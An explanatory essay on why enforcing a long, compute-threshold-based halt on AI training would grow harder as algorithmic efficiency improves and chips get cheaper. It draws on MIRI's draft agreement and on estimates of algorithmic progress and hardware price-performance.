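# The rising cost of enforcing a long halt on AI development as computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve

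## What a long halt controls, and why the task might grow

A halt on AI development is a legally enforced ban, meant to last years or decades, on training AI models beyond a set limit. No government has imposed one. Detailed proposals usually state the limit as an amount of computation because of how developers make modern AI systems.

AI models like those behind ChatGPT are very large collections of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers, using enormous amounts of data, until the model's outputs are good. It starts with pre-training on broad data, which gives the model its general knowledge, and continues with post-training, which improves the model for particular uses and has traditionally taken far less computation. Inference is running the trained model, for instance to answer a question. Some companies publish the parameters of their finished models. Anyone can download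 and run these open-weight models, and governments cannot recall the copies by passing a law later.

Engineers measure computation, for both training and inference, in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step. The total used to train a model is its training compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens this total to the distance a car has traveled. A chip's FLOP per second would then correspond to the car's speed. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros and 10^25 is ten times as much. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which the law bans a training run or requires monitoring.

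### Why the limit falls on computing

Most people who want a halt care about what a model can do, and would rather limit that directly. But nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists, and by then it may be too late. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, say they would prefer a limit on capability, but they limit computation instead because no one can confidently predict before training what a new model will be able to do. A developer can estimate a run's training compute in advance, and an inspector can check the figure afterwards.

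Computation is also a reasonable but rough stand-in for capability. As training compute rises (with data and model size rising alongside), a model's prediction errors fall along a fairly smooth curve. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2×10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps are an artifact of all-or-nothing scoring. Even so, that kind of scoring is sometimes appropriate, since what matters about a self-driving car is whether it crashes. A halt should therefore set its threshold well below the point where anyone expects danger.

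AI chips are expensive physical objects that very few firms can make, and frontier training takes thousands of them. Scher and colleagues report that NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. A single company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce them. China's emerging supply chain makes chips somewhat harder to track, but a regulator who wants to know where the world's AI computing is can still start at a handful of factories, and there is no comparable starting point for tracking ideas or software.

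Training compute is an imperfect stand-in for what a model can do. Improvements made after pre-training, such as fine-tuning or better prompting, can help as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, and some help more than a twentyfold increase would. Specialized models in biology or chemistry may be dangerous at a scale far below any general threshold. For such reasons, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and having some way to update it. The exact threshold matters more in a halt, because a small difference in compute can determine whether a training run is allowed.

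### A worked-out example

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement. It is the most useful example to follow because it gives figures for nearly everything. Its purpose is to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries would join, and a technical body would run the inspections.

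Member states would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. The run could begin only after American and Chinese inspectors, both physically present, had approved it in writing. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train freely. A separate ban would cover post-training above 10^23 FLOP, because by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of those are open-weight, so the drafters gave up on preventing their use and aimed only to stop large modifications.

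The 10^24 FLOP limit was already strict when it was published. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, had taken about 3×10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expected danger with mid-2025 algorithms, to leave some margin for algorithmic improvement.

A limit on training runs is hard to enforce unless inspectors know where the chips are, so the draft sets a second limit, on hardware. It measures chips in H100-equivalents. An H100 is an NVIDIA chip that performs about 990 trillion operations per second at a standard precision. Owners of connected chips that total more than 16 H100-equivalents, the monitored cluster size, must declare them and accept inspection. That much hardware cost around $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, and puts one H100 at 3 to 10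 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

Sixteen H100s running at a lower numerical precision, and at half their theoretical speed, need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. Someone who stays just under the hardware limit could therefore do a forbidden training run in secret, but only very slowly. This delay protects against dangerous models only if training one takes roughly 10^24 FLOP. If 10^23 FLOP turned out to be enough, the same undeclared machines would get there in about ten weeks.

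The draft also restricts research into new training methods that would greatly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or greatly cut the computation it needs, ways of spreading training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. So would inference on existing models, though larger clusters would be monitored. Scher and colleagues warn that once somebody has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm merely by running, governments would have to control inference as well, by more invasive means.

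The drafters write that the halt would last "potentially decades." They would lift the restrictions once the field of alignment, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, had years of demonstrated success. They also want strong controls on misuse, a globally monitored project to build a superintelligence, and consensus that alignment methods would work on it. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

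Existing laws also set compute thresholds, but the MIRI draft goes further. *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities." The model's provider must assess risks, test the model and report serious incidents. The European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far.

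California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26. The state's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in the legal archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers of models above this threshold to publish a transparency report with each new model and to report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have since adopted laws with the same threshold, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

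These laws impose duties but don't stop anyone from training a model. MIRI's ban would start at a tenth of the European compute threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. Legislators have still run into a problem that a long halt would face, which is that dangerous models may come to need less compute than the threshold. California's bill includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that efficiency gains could put more capable and riskier models under the 10^26 line. Both the European and the Californian laws provide for revising their thresholds. An outdated threshold would be more serious in a halt than in a disclosure law, because it may allow the model the halt was meant to prevent, rather than just leave some paperwork unfiled.

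### Where the argument comes from

The worry is older than language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and a founder of MIRI, adapted Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, into a joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by a point every 18 months. Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* repeats it. The numbers are not meant literally, but the underlying claim is that technology keeps lowering the skill and resources needed to cause a catastrophe, so the number of people to worry about keeps growing.

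A commenter on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security (2015), wrote that they could probably find enough information online to build a nuclear bomb but could not get the materials. A halt based on computing power likewise relies on chips being hard to get. The analogy fails in one respect, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given AI system every year, while the plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink in this way.

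The argument took its present form in 2023, when Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate about pausing AI. Scott Alexander summarized the debate in *Pause For Thought* on Astral Codex Ten. He imagined a government that lets only heavily regulated companies own computers bigger than a laptop. At first, nobody could train a good model on a laptop, or even on a cluster of them. But training methods get more efficient and laptops get faster every year, so at some point, perhaps decades away, a laptop would be enough. The government would then have to ban all computing, restrict it to increasingly primitive machines, or accept that AI was going to happen. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, argued that enforcement would probably get harder over time because training hardware keeps getting cheaper and smaller. Matthew Barnett feared that sustaining an indefinite pause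 would require increasingly draconian pressure.

Supporters of a halt mostly do not deny the trend. Yudkowsky now advocates a halt, and the website for his book with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, responds to critics on a page titled *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*. The page confirms this, suggesting both a limit of eight H100s and a research ban. It adds that the period in which AI needs enormous computing power "won't last forever."

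How much rising enforcement costs matter depends on how long the halt lasts. The open letter that set off much of the 2023 argument called for six months. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 1.7 in six months and a factor of about 59,000 in ten years. A threshold with a tenfold safety margin would easily outlast a six-month halt but would be useless long before the end of a ten-year one. There are other objections to a six-month pause (Alexander could find nobody in the debate who really supported one), but rising enforcement costs become a serious objection only to halts of around ten years or more.

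### The argument in five premises

The enforcement burden is the money, staff, monitoring and legal restrictions needed to keep a halt effective at a given time. The danger level, which nobody knows, is the smallest amount of training compute that would produce a catastrophically dangerous model with the methods known at the time.

1. The danger level falls while the halt lasts. Measurements of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods and data that lower the training compute needed for a given capability, bear on this. They all come from years of free research and heavy investment, so one also needs some view of how much progress would survive a ban.

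2. A fixed threshold therefore stops protecting anyone once the danger level drops beneath it. This is mostly a matter of arithmetic, but the date depends on how wide the gap was at the start. Tests of models trained just under the threshold could give some warning.

3. Lower thresholds bring in more and smaller machines. The relevant evidence is counts of chips, their prices and the speed of ordinary computers. Hardware price-performance, the computing speed that a given sum buys, enters the argument here. Cheaper chips leave the danger level where it is, since a training run takes the same number of FLOP on any machine, but they increase the number of people who can afford to reach it.

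4. Controlling those machines requires monitoring ordinary people and research. Here the questions are about engineering and precedent: what an inspector can detect from outside a building, what manufacturers can build into a chip, and how well states have controlled research on nuclear and chemical weapons.

5. At some point the cost is unacceptable or unpayable. "Unacceptable" is a judgment of value, and it draws on law, civil liberties and how bad one thinks the alternative is. "Unpayable" is a claim about what states are able to do and what voters will put up with. Alexander, for one, expects public support for a ban to give way when it starts to interfere with people's laptops and gaming rigs.

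Scher and colleagues accept much of this. They write that if the trends continue, widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They add that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor these computers, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable in any case. They conclude that the halt must include limits on research, so that the danger level falls more slowly or not at all. Belrose counted the same growing difficulty of enforcement as a reason not to begin a halt.

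The premises also don't establish when the burden of enforcement would become unsustainable. If that took forty years, it would be no objection to a halt that needs fifteen, but if it took five, it would defeat nearly every version of the proposal. Most of the disagreement is therefore about speed, starting with how quickly the training compute needed for a given capability has been falling.

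## How fast the training compute for a given capability falls

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after a training run of roughly 2×10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3.4×10^24 FLOP to train, a sixth as much as GPT-4, and did clearly better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on other standard tests. Training compute therefore fell nearly threefold a year over those 21 months. Since DeepSeek-V3 outperformed GPT-4, the compute needed just to match GPT-4 must have fallen faster than that.

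One pair of models isn't enough to determine the rate. Researchers have tried to measure it across dozens of models, and their central estimates of the fall range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year. The difference becomes huge over a long halt. Over five years, a threefold yearly fall would cut the training compute required by a factor of about 240, and a twentyfold yearly fall would cut it by a factor of 3.2 million.

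### Catching up and pushing ahead

People disagree partly because they use "algorithmic progress" to mean two different things. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the improvement in the most advanced models that comes from better methods and data rather than from more compute.

Catch-up is easier to measure than frontier progress because it takes only a release date, a test score and an estimate of training compute for each model. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating a counterfactual, such as how well 2012 methods would have worked with an amount of compute that nobody used in 2012. Researchers usually do this by training small models with the old methods and extrapolating.

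Catch-up may be faster because a follower can train on the outputs of the model it is chasing and already knows that the capability is achievable. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, Anson Ho gives two examples of how knowing that something is possible helps followers. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers), several other companies had their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute.

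Catch-up progress is the main concern in enforcing a halt. The halt caps the compute used in each training run, so inspectors need to know whether a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today will fit under a 10^24 FLOP cap next year. It matters less how much further a company could get with a larger run, because the halt already bans that run. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, classes catch-up progress as almost impossible to reverse.

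### Two ways of measuring the fall

In the simpler method, a researcher picks a test score and finds the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. If the training compute of these models is plotted on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, the points should lie near a straight line, and its slope is the yearly rate of decline. Ho calls this the "lines on a graph" approach in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review of the whole literature for Epoch AI.

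Each line rests on only a handful of models, so one unusual model can distort it. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. If compute kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12 (about 240 million) in a year, which is implausible. Grok 4 may just have been an inefficient model.

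The other method is to fit a statistical model that relates compute, capability and time across many AI systems. This uses more of the data, but the researcher has to assume the shape of the relationship, and a wrong assumption can make the estimate inaccurate.

For a long time the standard figure came from the statistical method. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analyzed language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. They measured performance by how well a model predicted the text in two standard collections. With updated data, their 95 percent interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year. The economist Parker Whitfill later pointed out a weakness in one of their statistical models: it assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given moment. According to Ho, the true growth rate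 in efficiency could be as much as nine times slower than that model estimated, or substantially faster. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also estimated a threefold annual fall in compute, with an interval of 2 to 40.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives this older range, an improvement of 2 to 6 times a year, from research published in 2024. The range is reasonable for the period it covers, but that period mostly came before reasoning models and before developers put much effort into post-training.

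Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to bring the statistical method up to date. Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, wear out within a year or two as scores approach the maximum, so it is hard to follow one for long. The researchers got around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute like this:

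C = k log F + b

Better methods let a developer reach the same capability, C, with less training compute, F. If they raise the quality of the methods and data, b, by Δb over a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k), where k is how much capability rises as compute grows.

To find k, the researchers needed models that differed in compute but not in recipe, so they used three generations of Llama, Meta's open-weight family, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The training compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

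The weakest part of the estimate is k, which comes from only twelve models. Using Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold fall each year, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives a 20-fold fall. Across the three model families, the intervals run from a factor of 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to discard it. In an appendix, they also estimated the fall by drawing lines, and got a median of about 10-fold a year, with individual results from 2 to 400. They considered this method less reliable than the main estimate and presented it only as a check.

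### The argument for a much faster fall

Aaron Scher, the lead author of the MIRI draft agreement, thought the better method was the one in the paper's appendix. In December 2025 he used it to draw his own trend lines from about 80 models released since GPT-4. He took the compute figures mostly from Epoch AI's database and measured capability with the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. He repeated the analysis at five-point intervals on the index.

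The median line fell 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the lines Scher trusted more fell 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. At those rates, the compute requirement halves every two to three months. The slowest line fell about twofold a year and the fastest about 30,000-fold. After considering the other literature, Scher raised his own estimate from threefold to 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

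As a sanity check he compared two open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training compute is roughly six FLOP for each parameter for each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens:

6 × (72 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Scher added 10% for post-training, bringing the total to 8.6×10^24 FLOP. About seven and a half months later, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only around 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token. Its total training compute was about 7.8×10^23 FLOP, about one-eleventh as much, and in its reasoning mode it outperformed the older model. That rate of decline is equivalent to about 46-fold per year.

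The training figure leaves out the cost of running the model. The new model reasons at length, so it produced around 60 million tokens on the index, against 8.5 million for the old one. At the prices Scher thought most representative, the test cost about $38 with the new model and $3.40 with the old, a roughly elevenfold increase, even though training the new model had taken eleven times less compute. Longer reasoning can't fully explain the drop in training compute, because the two base models were also very close in ability before any reasoning training.

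Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected to Scher's analysis on several grounds. He first argued that the steep lines came from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had reportedly used extra compute to make up for poor methods. Any developer that came after them, he said, would look efficient by comparison. When Scher reran the numbers without either model, the average dropped from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah conceded that his claim had been wrong, but he still thought the drop in the average was large for the removal of two data points, and he preferred the median.

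Shah also took the spread of the slopes as a sign that the method was unreliable. One line was nearly flat, falling by a factor of 1.15 a year, under stricter rules about which compute estimates to accept, while looser rules made some lines fall by factors of billions or more. Scher agreed that no particular number deserved much confidence. But in his main analysis only three of the lines fell less than tenfold a year, which he thought was enough to show that threefold was too low.

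The objection that seems hardest to answer is that a small new model may match a large old one on the index without matching it at much else. Developers increasingly train toward popular benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Scher accepted this as an important limitation. It matters a good deal to a halt, because a model can score well on benchmarks without being able to help build a bioweapon or a superintelligence. The index also makes old models look worse than they were, because it tests skills, such as using software tools, that hardly any developers were training for two years earlier.

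Shah and Scher also disagreed about reasoning models. Shah argued that these models shift part of the cost from training to inference, so training compute no longer measures the full cost of a capability. Scher replied that inference costs are small compared with what a malicious group could spend, and cited a study in which AI systems produced working software exploits for about $24 each. Shah answered that current models are far from being able to do catastrophic things, and that inference costs are significant for the hardest tasks they can usefully do. On enforcing a halt, both are partly right. A group that needs to succeed only once can afford a lot of inference. But as Barnett notes, if dangerous results take a very large amount of inference, only big clusters may be able to supply it, and inspectors would already be watching those.

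By the end, Scher and Shah held similar views, and Shah agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index at its release on September 29, 2025, after about 3.8×10^24 FLOP of training. Both forecast the least training compute that would be enough to score 65 a year later. Scher forecast 1.9×10^23 FLOP, a twentyfold fall, with an 80 percent interval from 1.9×10^22 to 1.9×10^24. Shah forecast 3×10^23, a fall of nearly thirteenfold, with an interval from 6×10^22 to 10^24. He added that this target would overstate what he considered real catch-up progress.

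The date has passed, and no one seems to have publicly scored the two forecasts. Scoring them would not be straightforward, because it would require a trustworthy compute estimate for the best-performing small model and an index that still measured the same thing. Scher himself expected the index's mix of tests to change. The forecasts are still informative, because DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was well above 10^24 FLOP, the threshold at which the MIRI draft would ban training. Both central forecasts were that, within a year, a model would score as high with training compute well below that threshold, in the range where training needs only approval.

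### Where the estimates leave the rate

After reviewing this evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026, Ho's best guess was that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 10 a year, counting post-training, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. He presented this as a rough personal judgment that might shift from day to day.

| Estimate | Method | Central rate per year | Range |
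|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Statistical, pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Statistical | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main estimate | Statistical, with k from Llama models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), appendix | Lines | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Scher (2025), overall view | Lines, plus other literature | 20× | 2× to 200× |
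| Epoch AI (2026) | Judgment from the literature | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Some of the ranges are statistical intervals, others are one person's credible range, and the appendix figure is the spread of individual lines.

Ho doubts that different approaches would all point to several-fold yearly progress by coincidence. Other evidence gives him some support. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, which implies progress of 2 to 5 times a year. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold in 2025, in a remark that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes. But the estimates are not fully independent. Ho contributed to four of the six rows, and Scher took his compute figures from Ho's organization, Epoch AI, so an error in its database could affect several estimates at once. Scher found wrong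 compute figures there for a couple of models, which had led an early version of his analysis to give 200 times a year.

Drawing the lines also introduces a bias. The method selects the model trained with the least compute at each score, so it tends to pick models whose compute has been underestimated and miss those whose compute has been overestimated. This is a reason to lean toward the lower end of Scher's results. However, most closed models have no good public compute figures, and Shah expected their absence, if anything, to make the measured rate too low.

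A sensible working estimate is that the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls about tenfold a year, though threefold and thirtyfold are both plausible enough to plan for. The measurements stop at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of the group's work on the subject, has no newer estimate, although companies have since handed much more of their research to AI systems.

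### What drives the fall

A tenfold yearly rate seems strange given how little model designs have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 should be around a million times more efficient than GPT-2, yet the two have fairly similar designs. Ho doubts that better algorithms could account for a gain anywhere near that large.

Better data probably accounts for much of the fall, an argument Ho credits to the researcher Beren Millidge. Early language models learned from messy text straight from the web. Developers now filter that text heavily, adjust the mixture, and add large amounts of synthetic data, which is text written by other models for the purpose. They also pay for human-made data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion in 2025. A model that sees more useful examples needs fewer of them, and so less compute. Another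 part of the measured fall may come from scale-dependent improvements, which save proportionally more compute in large runs than in small ones. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), these could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023.

Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a stronger one, though people often use the word loosely for any training on a stronger model's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the language model BERT while using 3 percent of its training compute. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train BERT itself, so the size of the saving depends on whether one counts that compute.

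It is unclear how much compute distillation saves in general. When DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller Qwen models, this reduced the pre-training compute needed severalfold on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and a hundredfold or more on MATH, a set of competition problems. The gap suggests that distillation transfers narrow skills better than broad ones. Results also get worse as the distilled model gets smaller. On GPQA, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The smallest model still scored 83.9 percent on MATH. Based on broader sets of tests, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed severalfold. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than the one it was distilled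 from could keep the same broad set of abilities.

The catch-up rate is an imperfect guide to how fast the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls, because part of that rate comes from distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one. If governments halt development before anyone has trained a dangerous model, the first group to attempt one in secret will have no stronger model to learn from, so that part of the rate won't apply. The group could still learn from everything released before the halt, including open-weight models. Since January 2026, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by only about four months on average, according to Epoch AI's capabilities index. If the halt comes after someone has trained a dangerous model, and outsiders can access its outputs or parameters, the full catch-up rate applies.

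Post-training is the least understood driver. Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that the first reasoning models improved results on benchmarks such as GPQA and MATH by as much as about ten times more training compute would have. Davidson and colleagues (2023) estimated that individual post-training techniques are usually equivalent to between 5 and 30 times more training compute. These are single jumps, and nobody has been able to turn them into a yearly rate, because companies publish almost nothing about how much compute they use for post-training. A single jump can also distort a trend as short as Scher's, whose data cover roughly two and a half years that include the arrival of reasoning models. If reasoning models alone contributed a factor of ten, they account for a substantial part of the fall he measured, and his trend can't be used to predict whether another such jump is coming.

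### The falling price of a given score

Prices are another measure of the same process, and companies publish them while mostly keeping their training compute secret. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell by a factor of about 13 per year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 percent on the hardest set of GPQA questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

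The price of reaching a given score falls fastest when the score is new. Just after a model first reaches it, the price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, and two years later at 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors arrive. If training compute behaves similarly, estimates from recent models would exaggerate the long-run rate, because they mostly capture the first year or so after a score becomes possible. The slower, later rate would matter much more for a halt that lasts decades.

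Other measures give much smaller numbers. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index from over 21,000 posted prices and adjusted it for model quality. The index fell by 0.73 log points a year, so prices roughly halved annually. The price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token dropped. Zhu also found that removing benchmarks with signs of leaked questions changed the index by 0.49 log points a year but barely affected how the models ranked. This supports Shah's worry about contaminated tests, which can badly distort a rate even when they leave the ranking intact.

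The price of AI can fall because sellers accept thinner margins or chips get cheaper, as well as because algorithms improve. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *The Price of Progress* (2025). They found that the price of a given benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host and whose prices should therefore stay close to the cost of running them. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* shows that open-model prices have fallen more slowly, and more evenly across quality levels, than prices in the whole market. After dividing out the falling price of hardware, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithms improved about threefold a year.

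This threefold figure is for running models, so it is compatible with a tenfold fall in training compute. The cost of running a model depends mainly on its size, while training compute depends on its size multiplied by the amount of training data. If a developer can make a model a third of the size and train it on a third of the data, training compute falls ninefold. In practice, developers often train small models on more data because small models are cheap to run, which offsets some of the saving. Scher took the price trends as a small reason to lower his estimate of the training rate.

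## How fast computing hardware gets cheaper and spreads

Computing hardware is also getting cheaper, but much more slowly than the training compute needed for a given capability is falling. The performance per dollar of AI chips has recently risen by about 50% a year. At that rate, chips take nearly six years to deliver the tenfold saving that better methods and data deliver in one year.

### The price of a unit of computing

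Epoch AI estimates that the computing speed a dollar buys in AI chips grew 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent, so it doubled about every 1.7 years. For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the total computing speed of the AI chips sold by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation.

The growth was very uneven. Price-performance rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Twelve quarters that include one big change of generation are a weak basis for a ten-year forecast. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a slower long-run pace, a doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32 percent a year. NVIDIA's GB300, however, offers about 37 times as much computing per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, a gain of nearly 50 percent a year. The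 GB300 also costs about 5.5 times as much, so computing has become cheaper while buying even one top chip has become more expensive.

AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first designed for video games. The best available trend for consumer graphics cards dates from 2022, when Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across GPUs of all kinds and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. Gaming cards probably improved at roughly the slower rate, at least until prices rose in 2026.

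Part of the past improvement came from less exact arithmetic. Chips once used 32 bits (binary digits) for each number in an AI model, and now they commonly use 8 or 4. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, so going from 32 to 8 makes a chip about four times faster at work where the added rounding is acceptable. The 49 percent figure excludes this gain because Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same rating. This makes the figure better for predicting future improvement, since numbers already cut to 4 bits can be shortened little or no further.

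The MIRI draft's numbers show what the trend could do to a halt. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could own without declaring them, need about two years to reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025. If price-performance grows 49 percent a year for ten years, the same computing speed will cost:

16 × $26,000 ÷ 1.49^10 ≈ $416,000 ÷ 54 ≈ $7,700

A training run that takes the budget of a well-funded university lab in 2025 would cost about as much as a used car in 2035. Epoch AI's interval implies a cost between $2,600 and $19,000, and the slower long-run trend implies $26,000. These figures cover only the chips, not servers or electricity. The electricity bill should fall nearly as fast, because leading chips do about 40 percent more computation per watt each year.

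Prices depend on the seller's margin as well as on technology. Google's TPU v6e chip provides almost six times as much computing per dollar as an H100, and the GB300 provides a little over twice as much. Google's advantage comes partly from paying its manufacturing partners directly, which avoids NVIDIA's high margin. If competition or a collapse in demand eliminated that margin, computing could get much cheaper without any technical progress.

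### How many chips exist, and who has them

The price of computing, the total stock of chips, and the number of people who own a capable machine affect enforcement in different ways, though people often confuse price with the other two. Price determines who could afford a forbidden training run, while the stock determines how much hardware inspectors have to account for. The number of owners matters most for how much a halt would affect ordinary life, and it is the hardest of the three to find out.

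By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running, because data centers take time to install new chips. The stock tripled during 2025. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, during the first rush after ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the latest yearly growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times. At that rate, the total would reach around 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

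Most of this growth comes from spending. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital expenditure by about 70 percent a year. Multiplying that 1.7-fold increase by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in performance per dollar gives total growth of about 2.5-fold a year. If a halt ended the investment boom, it would remove most of that growth even if chips kept improving.

An H100-equivalent is a rough unit because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it from a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, which does not account for memory or the links between chips. Li took those into account and found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the same year. Counting in H100-equivalents can therefore badly understate how fast the capacity to run models is growing.

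Ownership of AI computing has become more concentrated as the total has grown. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The largest known data center, in Memphis, Tennessee, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that about 72 percent of the AI computing sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. This concentration would make the first years of a halt easier to enforce, since inspectors could cover most of the world's AI chips by dealing with a few companies and two governments.

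The remainder is still large. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be enough for about 41,000 clusters of 16 H100-equivalents, the limit in the MIRI draft. None of the stock figures include gaming cards, so they don't show how many individuals own a machine that could do useful AI work.

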